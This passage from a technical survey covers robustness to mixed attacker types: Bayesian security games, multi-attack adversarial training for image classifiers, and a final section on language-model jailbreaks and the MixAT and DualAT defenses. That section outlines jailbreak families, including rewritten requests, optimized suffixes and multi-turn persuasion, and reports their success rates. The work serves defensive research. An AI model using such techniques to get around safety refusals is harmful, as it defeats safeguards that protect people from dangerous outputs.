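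These boundaries apply when all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake that an attacker causes is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the boundaries in the first row fall from 40% and 73% to about 6% and 22%. The calculation multiplies each probability by a measure of harm, so an error in that measure has the same effect as an error in the prior.

### What a wrong belief costs the guard

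In the patrol game, the guard does best by covering B if the share of type 1 attackers is below 2/7, and A if it is above. A guard who believes the two types are equally likely therefore covers A and expects to lose 2.

Suppose type 1 robbers are really only 10% of the total. Covering A then loses 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, while covering B would have lost 10 × 0.1 = 1. In general, a guard on the wrong side of the boundary loses an extra

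$$14\,\left|\,p-\tfrac27\,\right|$$

where p is the true share of type 1. The size of the error in the guard's belief doesn't appear in the formula. A guard who believes 50% when the truth is 90% is off by 40 points and loses nothing extra. A guard who believes 28% when the truth is 30% covers the wrong target, but this costs only 0.2. The expensive case is a true share far on the other side of the boundary. If the guard believes 28% and the truth is 80%, the loss is 8 when it could have been 0.8.

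### Planning for a range of priors

A defender who has an estimate but doesn't fully trust it can prepare for every prior close to it. Write π̂ for the estimated prior and ρ for the largest error the defender wants to guard against. The intermediate objective is the worst expected loss over all priors within that distance:

$$\max_{\pi:\ d(\pi,\hat\pi)\le\rho}\ \sum_k \pi_k R_k(\theta), \qquad d(\pi,\hat\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_k|\pi_k-\hat\pi_k|$$

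The distance d between two priors is the amount of probability that has to move between types to turn one into the other. At ρ = 0, the objective is the prior-weighted objective. At ρ = 1, it allows every prior, including those that put all the weight on one type, so it becomes the worst-type objective.

For a fixed defense, the worst allowed prior takes probability from the type that does the least damage and gives it to the type that does the most. As long as the least damaging type has at least ρ to give, the objective equals

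$$B_{\hat\pi}(\theta) + \rho\,\Big(\max_k R_k(\theta) - \min_k R_k(\theta)\Big)$$

The defender therefore pays a penalty for a defense that is much weaker against some types than others.

Suppose the guard thinks both types are equally likely, but the true probability of type 1 may differ from 1/2 by up to ρ. Always covering A does worst when type 1 is as rare as this range allows, with a loss of 4 × (1/2 + ρ) = 2 + 4ρ. Covering A with probability c = 5/7 loses 20/7, or about 2.86, under any prior. The two losses are equal at ρ = 3/14, or about 21 percentage points, so the guard should stay at A all night if ρ is smaller than this and switch to c = 5/7 if it is larger. A compromise such as c = 0.85 is never better than both plans, because the worst-case loss changes linearly between c = 5/7 and c = 1.

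The jump comes at 3/14 because that is the distance from an even split to the least favorable prior, 2/7. Once the range includes 2/7, the guard gains nothing by preparing for that range instead of all priors.

If the estimate comes from a count of past attacks, one possible value for ρ is two standard errors. With 22 robberies of known type, split evenly, that is just under 3/14, so even this small sample supports covering A. The image classifier needs around 330 correctly identified attacks, because a defender who estimates that 95% of attackers use ℓ∞ noise should prefer the specialist to MSD only if ρ is below about 2.4 percentage points. These figures account only for sampling error, so they are too low if the mix of attackers has changed since the count.

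### Penalties and risk measures

The limit ρ treats a prior just inside it as fully plausible and a prior just outside it as impossible. A smoother method allows every prior but subtracts a penalty that grows with its distance from the estimate. This is the mathematics of *convex risk measures*, which Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, brings into leader–follower games. The main example there is an entropic measure. Applied to losses from attacker types, it is

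$$\frac1\lambda\log\sum_k \hat\pi_k\,e^{\lambda R_k} \;=\; \max_\pi\Big\{\sum_k\pi_k R_k-\frac1\lambda\sum_k\pi_k\log\frac{\pi_k}{\hat\pi_k}\Big\}$$

where a larger λ means more caution. The 2019 penalty on unequal attack weights works in the same way, with squared differences in place of logarithms.

For the guard with an even prior, the best plan is to cover A with probability

$$c = \frac57 + \frac{0.065}{\lambda}$$

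or with certainty if the formula gives more than 1. The guard always covers A up to λ ≈ 0.23, then covers it with probability 0.85 at λ = 0.5 and 0.78 at λ = 1. The plan moves gradually toward 5/7 with no jump, which is an advantage for a defender who can't say exactly how cautious to be.

This example takes only the formula from Sinha, who studies uncertainty about the environment. Neither player can resolve that uncertainty before choosing a strategy, whereas an attacker knows its own type. Sinha's equilibrium results therefore don't apply directly to a prior over types. Even approximate equilibria are NP-hard to compute in these games.

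The paper adds the attacker's attitude to risk, which a list of attacker types would have to include. A risk-averse attacker may strictly prefer to randomize, because spreading attacks over several targets hedges against bad conditions. In an experiment with wildlife-protection data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the best patrols changed as a result.

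### Priors from experts

In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) measured how much errors in an expert's prior would hurt the defense. Their web application switches at random among four configurations, which combine two programming languages with two databases. They took the attacks and payoffs from a public database of software vulnerabilities, but the prior is a matter of judgment. It assigns 15% to "script kiddies" (attackers with little skill), 35% to database hackers and 50% to mainstream hackers.

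With this prior, the best plan was to use only two of the four configurations, each half the time. The defender's expected reward was −3.25, compared with −5 for switching uniformly among all four.

They then changed each probability in steps of 10%, from zero up to twice its original value, and rescaled the others. For each of the 60 resulting priors, they compared the original plan with the best plan for that prior and divided the shortfall by the size of the best plan's reward.

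| | Average normalized loss | Largest normalized loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the experts' prior | 0.061 | 2.35 |
| Uniform switching | 0.88 | 9 |

Errors about database hackers and mainstream hackers caused no loss, because the best plan stayed the same. The losses came from underestimating script kiddies, the least skilled and least common type. The largest single loss accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total over all 60 priors. A low average loss over possible errors can therefore include one large loss, so a defender should check each type separately.

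This test is fairly lenient because it varies only one type's share at a time and assumes that the experts listed the right types with the right attacks. But it is easy to run, and it shows which probability deserves more research.

### Priors from past attacks

Defenders who see many attacks could estimate the prior from their records. The US Coast Guard tried something similar against boats that fish illegally in the Gulf of Mexico. These boats enter US waters often, but the Coast Guard doesn't detect every incursion.

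Haskell, Kar and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS*, describe each fisherman's type by three weights, which measure how strongly patrols, the expected catch and the penalty for being caught affect the choice of where to fish. They rejected a prior over these types because there was too little data to justify any particular distribution, updating one would take a lot more data, and solving the resulting problem was slow.

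COmPASS, a patrol-planning system, keeps a set of plausible attacker types and plans for the worst of them. Experts and laboratory experiments can supply the initial set. The system then estimates a new type from each sighting and keeps only the extreme ones. It can also discard old sightings, so that the set reflects recent behavior and the worst case doesn't keep getting worse.

In simulations based on real fish data, with about 30 sightings every three months, COmPASS had a higher worst-case payoff than a method with no model of the fishermen's behavior and one that gave all fishermen the same weights. But COmPASS infers each set of three weights from a single location, so its estimates must be rough, and some of the extreme types may reflect noise more than any real fisherman.

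### Is planning for the worst type too cautious?

COmPASS did not account for the routes that real patrols can follow. Brown, Haskell and Tambe (2014), in *Addressing Scalability and Robustness in Security Games with Multiple Boundedly Rational Adversaries*, added them in a system called MIDAS, which also plans for the worst attacker type. They make the same argument against a prior. An earlier method for wildlife patrols assumed a normal distribution of types, which they consider hard to justify, and estimating even that distribution takes a lot of data. The Coast Guard began live tests of MIDAS patrols in July 2014.

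Their simulations used 10, 20, 40 or 80 types learned from Coast Guard data, on grids of 25 to 64 cells, with 30 random games for each grid size. They compared three plans by their payoff against the worst type:

- MIDAS did best for every number of types.
- A worst-type plan that at first ignored the patrol routes came second.
- A plan for a single type with the average of all the weights came last.

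The poor result for the average type agrees with what Kiekintveld and colleagues found when they replaced uncertain payoffs with their averages. However, the comparison doesn't include a plan that weights the separate types by a prior, and it scores every plan by the quantity that MIDAS maximizes. It therefore shows little about whether a defender with a decent prior should ignore that prior.

In *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe (2016) call worst-type planning "overly conservative" and the Bayesian alternative slow to compute. They argue that both need too much data to estimate either the distribution or each type's weights.

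Their own proposal uses one behavioral model for the whole population of attackers. Each target i has an attractiveness F_i, and an attacker chooses target i with probability F_i divided by the sum of the attractiveness of all targets. The defender knows only a lower and an upper limit for each F_i and plans for the values within those limits that are worst for it.

Suppose for simplicity that the limits don't depend on the patrol. If the attractiveness of both A and B lies between 2 and 3, the probability of an attack on A is between 2/5 and 3/5. With the damages from the patrol game, the guard should then always cover A. If the limits are 1 and 3 for both targets, the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. This range includes 2/7, so the guard should use c = 5/7, the same as the worst-type plan. The intervals therefore make the plan less cautious only if the data can keep them narrow.

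Nguyen and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the best plan for given intervals, but they report no experiments, so no measurements support the charge of excessive caution. The minimax inequality, which Brown and colleagues also derive for their game, can be used to bound the loss from caution. If the prior is right, this loss is at most the best expected payoff under that prior minus the payoff that the worst-type plan guarantees.

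For the guard with an even prior, the gap is 2.86 − 2 = 0.86, and the cautious plan does lose that much more than necessary, an increase of 43%. For the image classifier with 95% ℓ∞ attackers, the specialist's expected accuracy is 49.0% and MSD guarantees 48.0%, so the cautious choice gives up at most one percentage point. Planning for the worst type is therefore too conservative for the guard, if the even split is reliable, but sacrifices little accuracy for the classifier. Neither approach is always better, but a defender can compute this gap before choosing between them.

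### Attackers who change their methods

A Bayesian Stackelberg game lets each type of attacker respond to the defense but keeps the share of each type fixed. Real attackers can learn new methods, and a defense built around the prior gives them a reason to do so.

Suppose the guard always covers A, and some robbers who used to attack A learn to attack B, making type 2 more common. Starting from an even split, always covering A becomes worse than the cautious plan once more than 3/7 of the type 1 robbers have switched. If they all switch, the loss doubles from 2 to 4. Under the cautious plan (c = 5/7), a robber does the same expected damage at either target, so the guard's loss doesn't depend on how many switch.

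The specialist classifier has the same problem. Its error rate is 49.3% under ℓ∞ attacks and 84% under ℓ1 attacks, so an attacker who learns the ℓ1 method can raise the error rate by about 35 percentage points. MSD's error rate is 52% under ℓ∞ attacks and 47% under ℓ1 attacks. The records that suggested 95% of attacks were ℓ∞ would also predate the use of the specialist, when attackers had different incentives.

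### Attackers who pretend to be another type

An attacker can also mislead a defender who is trying to learn. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The guard loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 from A or 1 from B.

If the attacker responds honestly, the guard learns to cover A three-quarters of the time. The attacker then expects 3/4 from either target and attacks A, so the guard loses 1/4 on average. Suppose the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth 1. The guard concludes that both targets are equally attractive and covers each half the time. The attacker still attacks A, which is consistent with the pretense, and now expects 3/2, while the guard's average loss rises to 1/2.

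| | Guard covers A | Attacker's gain | Guard's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker | 3/4 of the time | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Attacker who feigns another type | 1/2 of the time | 3/2 | 1/2 |

Gan and colleagues prove that this happens throughout the class of security games they study. An attacker can always do as well as possible by misleading the defender into playing the *maximin strategy*, the best strategy against an attacker who wants only to do damage. The defender then gains nothing from learning, because it could have computed that strategy without observing anyone.

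The defender can respond by sometimes playing a strategy that looks suboptimal. In the example, the guard could announce that whenever an even split seems best, A will get 50% coverage and B only 49%. An attacker who valued both targets equally would then strictly prefer B. An attacker pretending to have those values must also attack B, for an expected gain of about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from being honest.

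Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best such policy from a list of possible types, and a heuristic for when the defender has no list. In randomly generated games, both clearly improved the defender's payoff compared with ignoring manipulation. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker never stops pretending, even when suddenly switching targets would be more profitable. They also consider only a single attacker, so their results don't show how much one deceiver could distort a defender's estimate of a whole population.

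### Learning the mix of types

If attackers respond honestly, a defender who faces them repeatedly can improve the prior. Researchers measure the defender's success by *regret*, the total payoff lost over T rounds compared with the best fixed strategy. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. If regret is proportional to √T, the average halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

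Bollini and colleagues consider a leader who knows neither the followers' payoffs nor how common each type is. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee no-regret learning if the leader sees only the followers' actions. Their proof uses a large family of games. In each game, one action benefits the leader, and the followers choose it only if the leader's strategy falls in a small hidden region. Outside that region, every game looks the same, so the leader has to try one region after another.

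The number of regions grows exponentially with the precision of the payoffs. If each payoff takes 32 bits to write down, the regret can reach the order of 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, even with only a few actions and types. Ordinary games may be much easier, but the leader cannot know in advance that it is playing one.

The outlook is much better if the leader learns each follower's type after the round. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of about √T, which works in stages with a shrinking tolerance ε:

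1. Estimate how common each type is, using on the order of 1/ε² rounds.
2. Set aside types rarer than about ε, since learning how they respond would take too many rounds.
3. For the remaining types, learn which strategies lead to which responses.
4. Discard strategies that are clearly worse than the best by more than about ε, then halve ε and repeat.

Halving the tolerance makes the first step four times as long. The regret also grows exponentially with the number of actions the leader has, and earlier work had shown that this growth is unavoidable even with a single type.

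Knowing the payoffs makes actions far more informative, because the leader can work out which types would have chosen them. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes known payoffs and an unknown distribution of types, with several followers in each round. Regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, whether the leader observes the followers' types or only their actions.

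| Leader knows the payoffs | Leader sees | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No | Actions only | No useful guarantee |
| No | Types and actions | About √T |
| Yes | Actions only | About √T, with a factor that can be very large |
| Yes | Types | About √T, with a much smaller factor |

The bound can be much larger when the leader sees only the followers' actions than when it sees their types. With ten followers, each with three possible types and two actions, and a leader with five actions, the followers' types can combine in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. The bound is about √(5T) if the leader sees the types, because it then needs to learn only how well its own strategies do, and about 59,049 × √T if it sees only actions. These are upper limits that leave out constants and logarithms, so the true difference may be smaller.

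Both papers assume that the distribution of types stays fixed and that followers care only about the current round. An attacker who pretends to be another type violates the second assumption. For a distribution that changes over time, Bollini and colleagues point to earlier algorithms that work even if an adversary picks the type in every round, but those algorithms require the leader to know every type's payoffs.

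Feedback about an attacker's type is also hard to get. Police may learn an attacker's aims after an arrest, and a bank may trace a fraud, but the operator of an image classifier may not even know that an input was an attack. The prior for such a system could therefore remain a guess for a long time.

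## Attacks missing from the list

A defender who leaves rotations out of the union, or gives the rotating attacker a prior probability of zero, trains as if nobody will ever rotate a picture. The loss under rotation never enters the objective, so minimizing the objective doesn't limit that loss. Planning for a range of priors doesn't help either, because those priors only divide probability among types already on the list.

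The exception is an unlisted set that lies inside a listed one, as the few-pixel attacker's changes lie inside the ℓ1 ball of radius 12. A listed type of noise still counts as a missing attack if its radius is larger than the one listed. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to cover many attack types and strengths with mixed training, new loss functions, larger models and ensembles, and concludes that the gains have been limited so far.

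If only a few attackers use unlisted methods, the damage is limited. Suppose the expected error under the listed types is 30%, but 5% of attackers use an unlisted method. The true error is then between 28.5% and 33.5%. This range may no longer hold if the other 95% can learn the new method.

### Attacks that combine two listed ones

The union objective lets an attacker choose noise or rotation for each picture, but not a mix of both. Tramèr and Boneh study an *affine attacker*, who uses a share β of one attack's budget and 1 − β of the other's. At β = 1/2, for instance, the attacker may add noise of up to 4/255 and rotate the picture by up to 15 degrees. At β = 0 or β = 1, only one attack remains, so the affine attacker can do everything the union allows.

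For a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded attacks gains nothing. Such a classifier adds up weighted pixel values, and the attacker has to push this score past a threshold. If the full ℓ∞ budget can move the score by A and the full ℓ1 budget by B, the mixture can move it by at most

$$\beta A + (1-\beta)B \;\le\; \max(A, B)$$

Suppose the score is 3.2 above the threshold, ℓ∞ noise can lower it by 3, and an ℓ1 change can lower it by 2. An even mixture of the two lowers it by 2.5, which is worse for the attacker than ℓ∞ noise alone.

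This argument holds only if the damage is proportional to the budget, which is not true of rotation. A rotation of 30 degrees might lower the score by 2 and a rotation of 15 degrees by 1.9. Using half of each budget would then lower the score by 1.5 (noise) + 1.9 (rotation) = 3.4, which is enough to fool the classifier, although neither attack could do so alone.

In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial dataset, a rotation moves the strong feature to one of N positions. An attacker limited to half of those positions still has an even chance of reaching the most damaging one. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the affine attacker does strictly better than the union against any linear classifier that gives positive weight to every feature and the most weight to the strong one.

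They then attacked networks that they had trained with MAX.

| Dataset and attacks | Accuracy under the union | Accuracy under the affine attacker | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 points |

Tramèr and Boneh think the last row agrees with the linear theory. The drop is still 31 of the 1,000 test pictures, so mixing may help the attacker slightly. Neural networks are only roughly linear. In the settings of the artificial dataset where resisting both attacks requires a nonlinear classifier, no classifier can resist the affine attacker.

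Assuming that attacks share a budget is also fairly generous to the defender, since a real attacker can add full-strength noise to a fully rotated picture. *Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a stronger attacker who applies all the listed perturbations in the most damaging order.

Combined attacks are at least easy to foresee, because the defender already knows the attacks they combine. The difficulty is that there are so many of them. The 21 attacks used to test CAS make 210 pairs, and each pair can also vary in β and in the order of the attacks.

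### Training without one attack, then testing on it

To estimate how a defense will handle an unlisted attack, a researcher can leave a known attack out of training and then test the defense against it. Maini and colleagues did this on MNIST by dropping the ℓ2 ball from MSD training. Accuracy fell by 2 points under ℓ2 gradient attacks and by 1 point under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ gradient attacks.

This was an easy test because, for a linear classifier, the geometric argument behind E-AT already covers ℓ2 changes of up to about 1.73 at these radii, which is close to the test radius of 2. Gradient attacks also miss many weaknesses on MNIST. Maini and colleagues caution that there is no principled reason to expect protection outside the listed sets.

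They also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with common corruptions, such as blur and compression. A standard network classified 66.0% correctly, MSD 74.2%, AVG 76.8%, and the network trained only against ℓ2 attacks 82.7%. The last three each scored 7 to 8 points lower than on clean pictures, so most of the difference between them comes from their clean accuracy. Training against more types of attack therefore gave no visible extra protection, although no attacker was choosing these corruptions.

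Results can be far worse when the missing attack is less like the listed ones. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks. Accuracy was 70.0% under ℓ2 attacks and 80.3% under Glitch, an attack outside the norm balls, but only 0.8% under StAdv, which bends the picture slightly. Average accuracy over all 12 attacks was 44%, while union accuracy was 0.1%. Testing one held-out attack is therefore not enough to predict accuracy under another.

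### Known, unforeseen and later attacks

In their 2024 paper, Dai and colleagues separate three problems by what the defender and the attacker know:

- Simultaneous multiattack robustness: both know the same list of several attacks, and the list doesn't change. MAX, AVG and MSD address this problem.
- Unforeseen attack robustness: the attacker has a method that the defender did not consider, and the defender cannot change the model after deploying it.
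- Continual adaptive robustness: both lists can grow over time, and the defender can update the model.

The last problem includes the other two, because at any moment the defender has known attacks to resist and may also face an unknown one. The speed of updates also matters. If retraining takes a week, an attacker can spend that week using a new method against a model that hasn't been trained to resist it.

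### Preparing for an unforeseen attack

The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues tries to make a network less sensitive in general by penalizing changes in its *logits*, the class scores that it converts into probabilities. Let d_k be the largest distance that attack k can move the logits, averaged over pictures. Apart from a small sampling term, the losses under two attacks satisfy

$$R_1(\theta)-R_2(\theta)\;\le\; M\,(d_1+d_2)$$

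where M limits how quickly the loss can change with the logits. The training method adds a multiple of d_k for the known attack to the usual loss.

The inequality helps motivate the penalty but gives no guarantee against an unforeseen attack. Suppose the known attack moves the logits by a distance of 0.4 and the unforeseen one moves them by 2. Halving the known attack's distance lowers the bound only from 2.4M to 2.2M, and the defender can't measure the unforeseen attack's distance. The method works only if training against one kind of sensitivity also reduces others.

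On CIFAR-10, it often did. Both networks in this table trained only against ℓ2 attacks.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| StAdv | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| ReColor, which shifts colors | 44.9% | 65.5% |
| Union of the four | 1.2% | 31.3% |
| Training time | 8.7 hours | 17.2 hours |

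This is an impressive gain for a loss of less than 2 points of clean accuracy, but it doesn't extend to every attack. In the test with 12 attacks, a weaker penalty raised union accuracy only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

Random noise can replace the attack in the penalty, but it reduces clean and ℓ∞ accuracy more than the attack does. With uniform noise, the union accuracy of a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 1.3% to 8.4%, but its clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.0% and its ℓ∞ accuracy from 51.0% to 40.6%.

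Another approach, *adversarial purification*, tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the rest. Small adversarial noise disturbs the relations between patches that this model relies on, so the defense adjusts the input to reduce the disturbance. It needs no list of norms, but a rotated picture may still have natural relations between its patches, which would leave the defense little to remove.

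### Updating a deployed model

The formal goal of continual adaptive robustness sets two limits on the union loss over all known attacks. The looser limit applies during a *grace period* after the defender discovers a new attack, and the tighter limit applies at all other times.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues first train a network against one attack, then fine-tune it for ten passes through the data each time a new attack appears. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacks appeared in this order: ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor.

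Fine-tuning only on the newest attack made the network less robust to earlier ones. Fine-tuning on StAdv reduced accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Accuracy against StAdv then fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after the ℓ∞ update and to 3.9% after the ReColor update. The better procedures therefore also trained on the earlier attacks. One used MAX without the logit penalty, and another combined the penalty with E-AT's rule of sampling more damaging attacks more often.

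| New attack | Accuracy under it before the update | | Update time (hours) | | Union accuracy on known attacks afterward | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | MAX | Penalty | MAX | Penalty | MAX | Penalty |
| StAdv | 2.1% | 48.2% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 12.5% | 15.4% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 35.2% | 35.7% |
| ReColor | 65.7% | 72.2% | 8.5 | 3.4 | 36.0% | 34.9% |

MAX ended with slightly higher union accuracy. The penalty did better during the waiting periods and made the updates faster. Its clean accuracy was also 4 points higher, at 87.6%.

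As the ℓ∞ row shows, updating the two networks against StAdv more than halved their accuracy under the next attack, ℓ∞. Before the update, their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 28.4% and 34.0%. Even with the penalty, the defender would have to accept an error of about 85% during the grace periods and 65% at other times to meet the formal goal on this sequence.

Training from scratch with MAX on all four attacks took 61 hours and gave 37.4% union accuracy and 84.3% clean accuracy. A defender who already has the fine-tuned network can add the fourth attack in 3.4 hours, but union accuracy is 2.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, training from scratch also gave better results than fine-tuning, so the loss from a fast update varies by dataset.

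Forgetting happens partly because every update changes the same weights. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) instead adds a small router for each new attack. The router combines the outputs of shared expert modules, and a separate network decides which router should handle each picture. To train that network without storing old pictures, the system keeps only the means and covariances of their features.

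After seven attacks in sequence on ImageNet, accuracy was between 60.7% and 64.1% under each attack and 75.9% on clean pictures. The best earlier method scored between 54.8% and 57.7% under attack and 71.5% on clean pictures. Several of the seven attacks, including FGSM and projected gradient descent, are different ways of searching for the same kind of noise, so the results don't show that the routers would work equally well if the attacks changed from noise to bent or recolored pictures.

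### Longer lists, reserved probability and delay

A defender who can name a likely attack can add it to the list. In *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, an earlier account of CAS, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) added the 18 attacks outside the norm balls three at a time. Average accuracy over all 21 attacks rose steadily, while accuracy under the norm-bounded attacks fell slightly. Clean accuracy after training on the full list was 85.3%, compared with 82.9% for the original ℓ∞-trained network. The paper calls the added attacks "unforeseen" because they were absent from the original training. But CAS does train on them, so the results don't measure protection against an attack still missing from the list.

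Adding a very different attack can make the tradeoff much worse. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared defenses on CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ noise and ACE, an attack that shifts colors across the whole picture.

| | ℓ∞ noise | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

Noise mostly changes fine detail, while color shifts change broad areas. TaFD groups known attacks by this difference and sends each picture to an expert for the predicted group. The result is more balanced, but its accuracy under noise is only about half of RAMP's. RAMP's accuracy under noise matches that of training against ℓ∞ noise alone.

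For attacks that nobody can name, a defender could reserve some prior probability ε for an unknown type. The prior then has to say how well each model would do against that type. If the defender assumes that every model would fail completely, the objective becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,B_\pi(\theta)+\varepsilon$$

which ranks the models exactly as before. The reserve makes the forecast more pessimistic but doesn't change the defense.

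Held-out attacks can give a more useful estimate. In the test with 12 attacks, the logit penalty lowered the ℓ2-trained network's clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised its average accuracy under the 11 unlisted attacks by 5.1 points. ℓ2 accuracy barely changed. If all other users are benign, the penalty is worthwhile once unknown attackers make up more than about 23% of users. If the unknown attack resembles StAdv, where the gain was 16.7 points, the threshold falls to about 8%. Because the threshold depends on the attack, a defender who reserves probability for unknown attacks still has to guess what they will look like.

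Updating after deployment avoids this guess, but leaves the model exposed until the update is ready. The grace period in the 2025 definition starts only when the defender discovers the attack. An attacker who finds a new method first can use it until somebody notices, which could take months, far longer than the 3.4 hours of fine-tuning.

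## Language models facing several kinds of jailbreak

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that someone has crafted to get around those safeguards and obtain an answer the model would normally refuse, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues define it in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). Jailbreaks come in several broad families:

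- Rewritten requests keep the same aim but put it in other words, for example as fiction or as a professional's question.
- Optimized text adds a string, often meaningless to a reader, that a search procedure has chosen because it makes a harmful answer more likely.
- Multi-turn persuasion spreads the attempt over a conversation.
- Changes to internal representations alter the numbers that the model computes from the text. The attacker needs access to the model's weights, so this family matters most for openly released models and as a training tool.

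### Mean and union success rates

Suppose a tester tries three attacks on each of 100 harmful requests, and each attack gets a harmful answer to 10 of them. The mean success rate is 10%, which is the prior-weighted measure with equal weights. The union measure is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, and it depends on the overlap:

- All three succeed on the same ten requests: 10%
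- They succeed independently of each other: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%
- They succeed on thirty different requests: 30%

The mean success rate can also hide one very effective attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small open models with five families of prompts. Against Llama-3-8B, obfuscation (disguising the wording) succeeded 64% of the time, hypothetical framing 18%, and the other three at most 2%. The mean across the five families was 17.2%, but an attacker who knows to use obfuscation succeeds almost four times as often.

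These figures count partial compliance as success. Counting only fully harmful answers lowers the mean for Llama-3-8B to 1.6%. Maple and colleagues note that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare.

### MixAT

Gradient methods can change pixels by small amounts but can't do the same to words. However, a language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs these embeddings within an ℓ2 ball, much as adversarial training on images perturbs pixels. This is fast, but the altered embeddings usually match no real text, and the trained models remain vulnerable to rewritten requests.

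Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine the two kinds of attack. For a harmful request x, their perturbation set is

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where R(x) contains persuasive rewrites of the request and δ is a change to the embeddings. With probability α, normally 0.5, a training batch starts from rewrites, and otherwise it starts from the original requests. The embedding attack then runs on top of either. The loss penalizes harmful answers, rewards refusals and includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

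The MixAT paper compares its method with DualAT, a variant that uses either a rewrite or an embedding change in each batch, but never both. DualAT trains on the union of the two sets of attacks, while MixAT trains against an attacker who combines them.

The table gives success rates on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, for 40 harmful requests. The seven attacks include simply asking.

| Training | Mean of seven attacks | Worst single attack | At least one succeeds |
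|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 (optimized text) | 21.1% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT (embedding changes) | 20.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Rewrites only | 22.1% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 6.1% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with some optimized text | 2.1% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Against each of the three methods that train on one family of jailbreaks, attacks succeed about 20% of the time on average, but an attacker who tries every attack succeeds on at least 70% of requests (the union rate). Training on a mix of families lowers both rates. One version of latent adversarial training, which alters the model's internal states, had a union rate of 52.5%, but the model's accuracy on an easy science test fell from 81.0% to 31.7%.

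With 40 requests, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the union rate. When Dékány and colleagues ran the attacks three times, that rate ranged from 40% to 70% for CAT and from 12.5% to 17.5% for MixAT. MixAT's lead over CAT is therefore clear, but its lead over DualAT could be partly due to chance.

MixAT training took about two hours on one H200 graphics processor and cost about $11. Adding optimized text raised this to 16 hours and $80, while R2D2 cost $192. Preparing all the attacks in advance against the original model, instead of recomputing them during training, roughly doubled the union rate on both models tested, to 25% for Zephyr-7B and 52.5% for Llama3-8B.

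### The training mixture as a prior

DualAT draws a rewrite with probability α and an embedding change with probability 1 − α. This amounts to training on the prior-weighted objective, as with random sampling of image attacks, where α is the assumed share of attackers who rewrite requests. The value α = 0.5 came from experiments on Zephyr-7B, which used no data on real attackers.

| Share of rewrites (α) | Union rate, DualAT | Union rate, MixAT |
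|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 20% | 72.5% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| 70% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 77.5% | 12.5% |

DualAT does well only when its training mixture of rewrites and embedding changes is fairly balanced. With no rewrites in training, rewrite attacks succeed on 47.5% of requests, and with only rewrites, optimized text succeeds on 55%. MixAT is much less sensitive to the proportion of rewrites, because even at 100% every rewrite is combined with an embedding change. A defender who trains on combined attacks may therefore not need as accurate a prior, although this evidence comes from one small model.

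### Successors to MixAT

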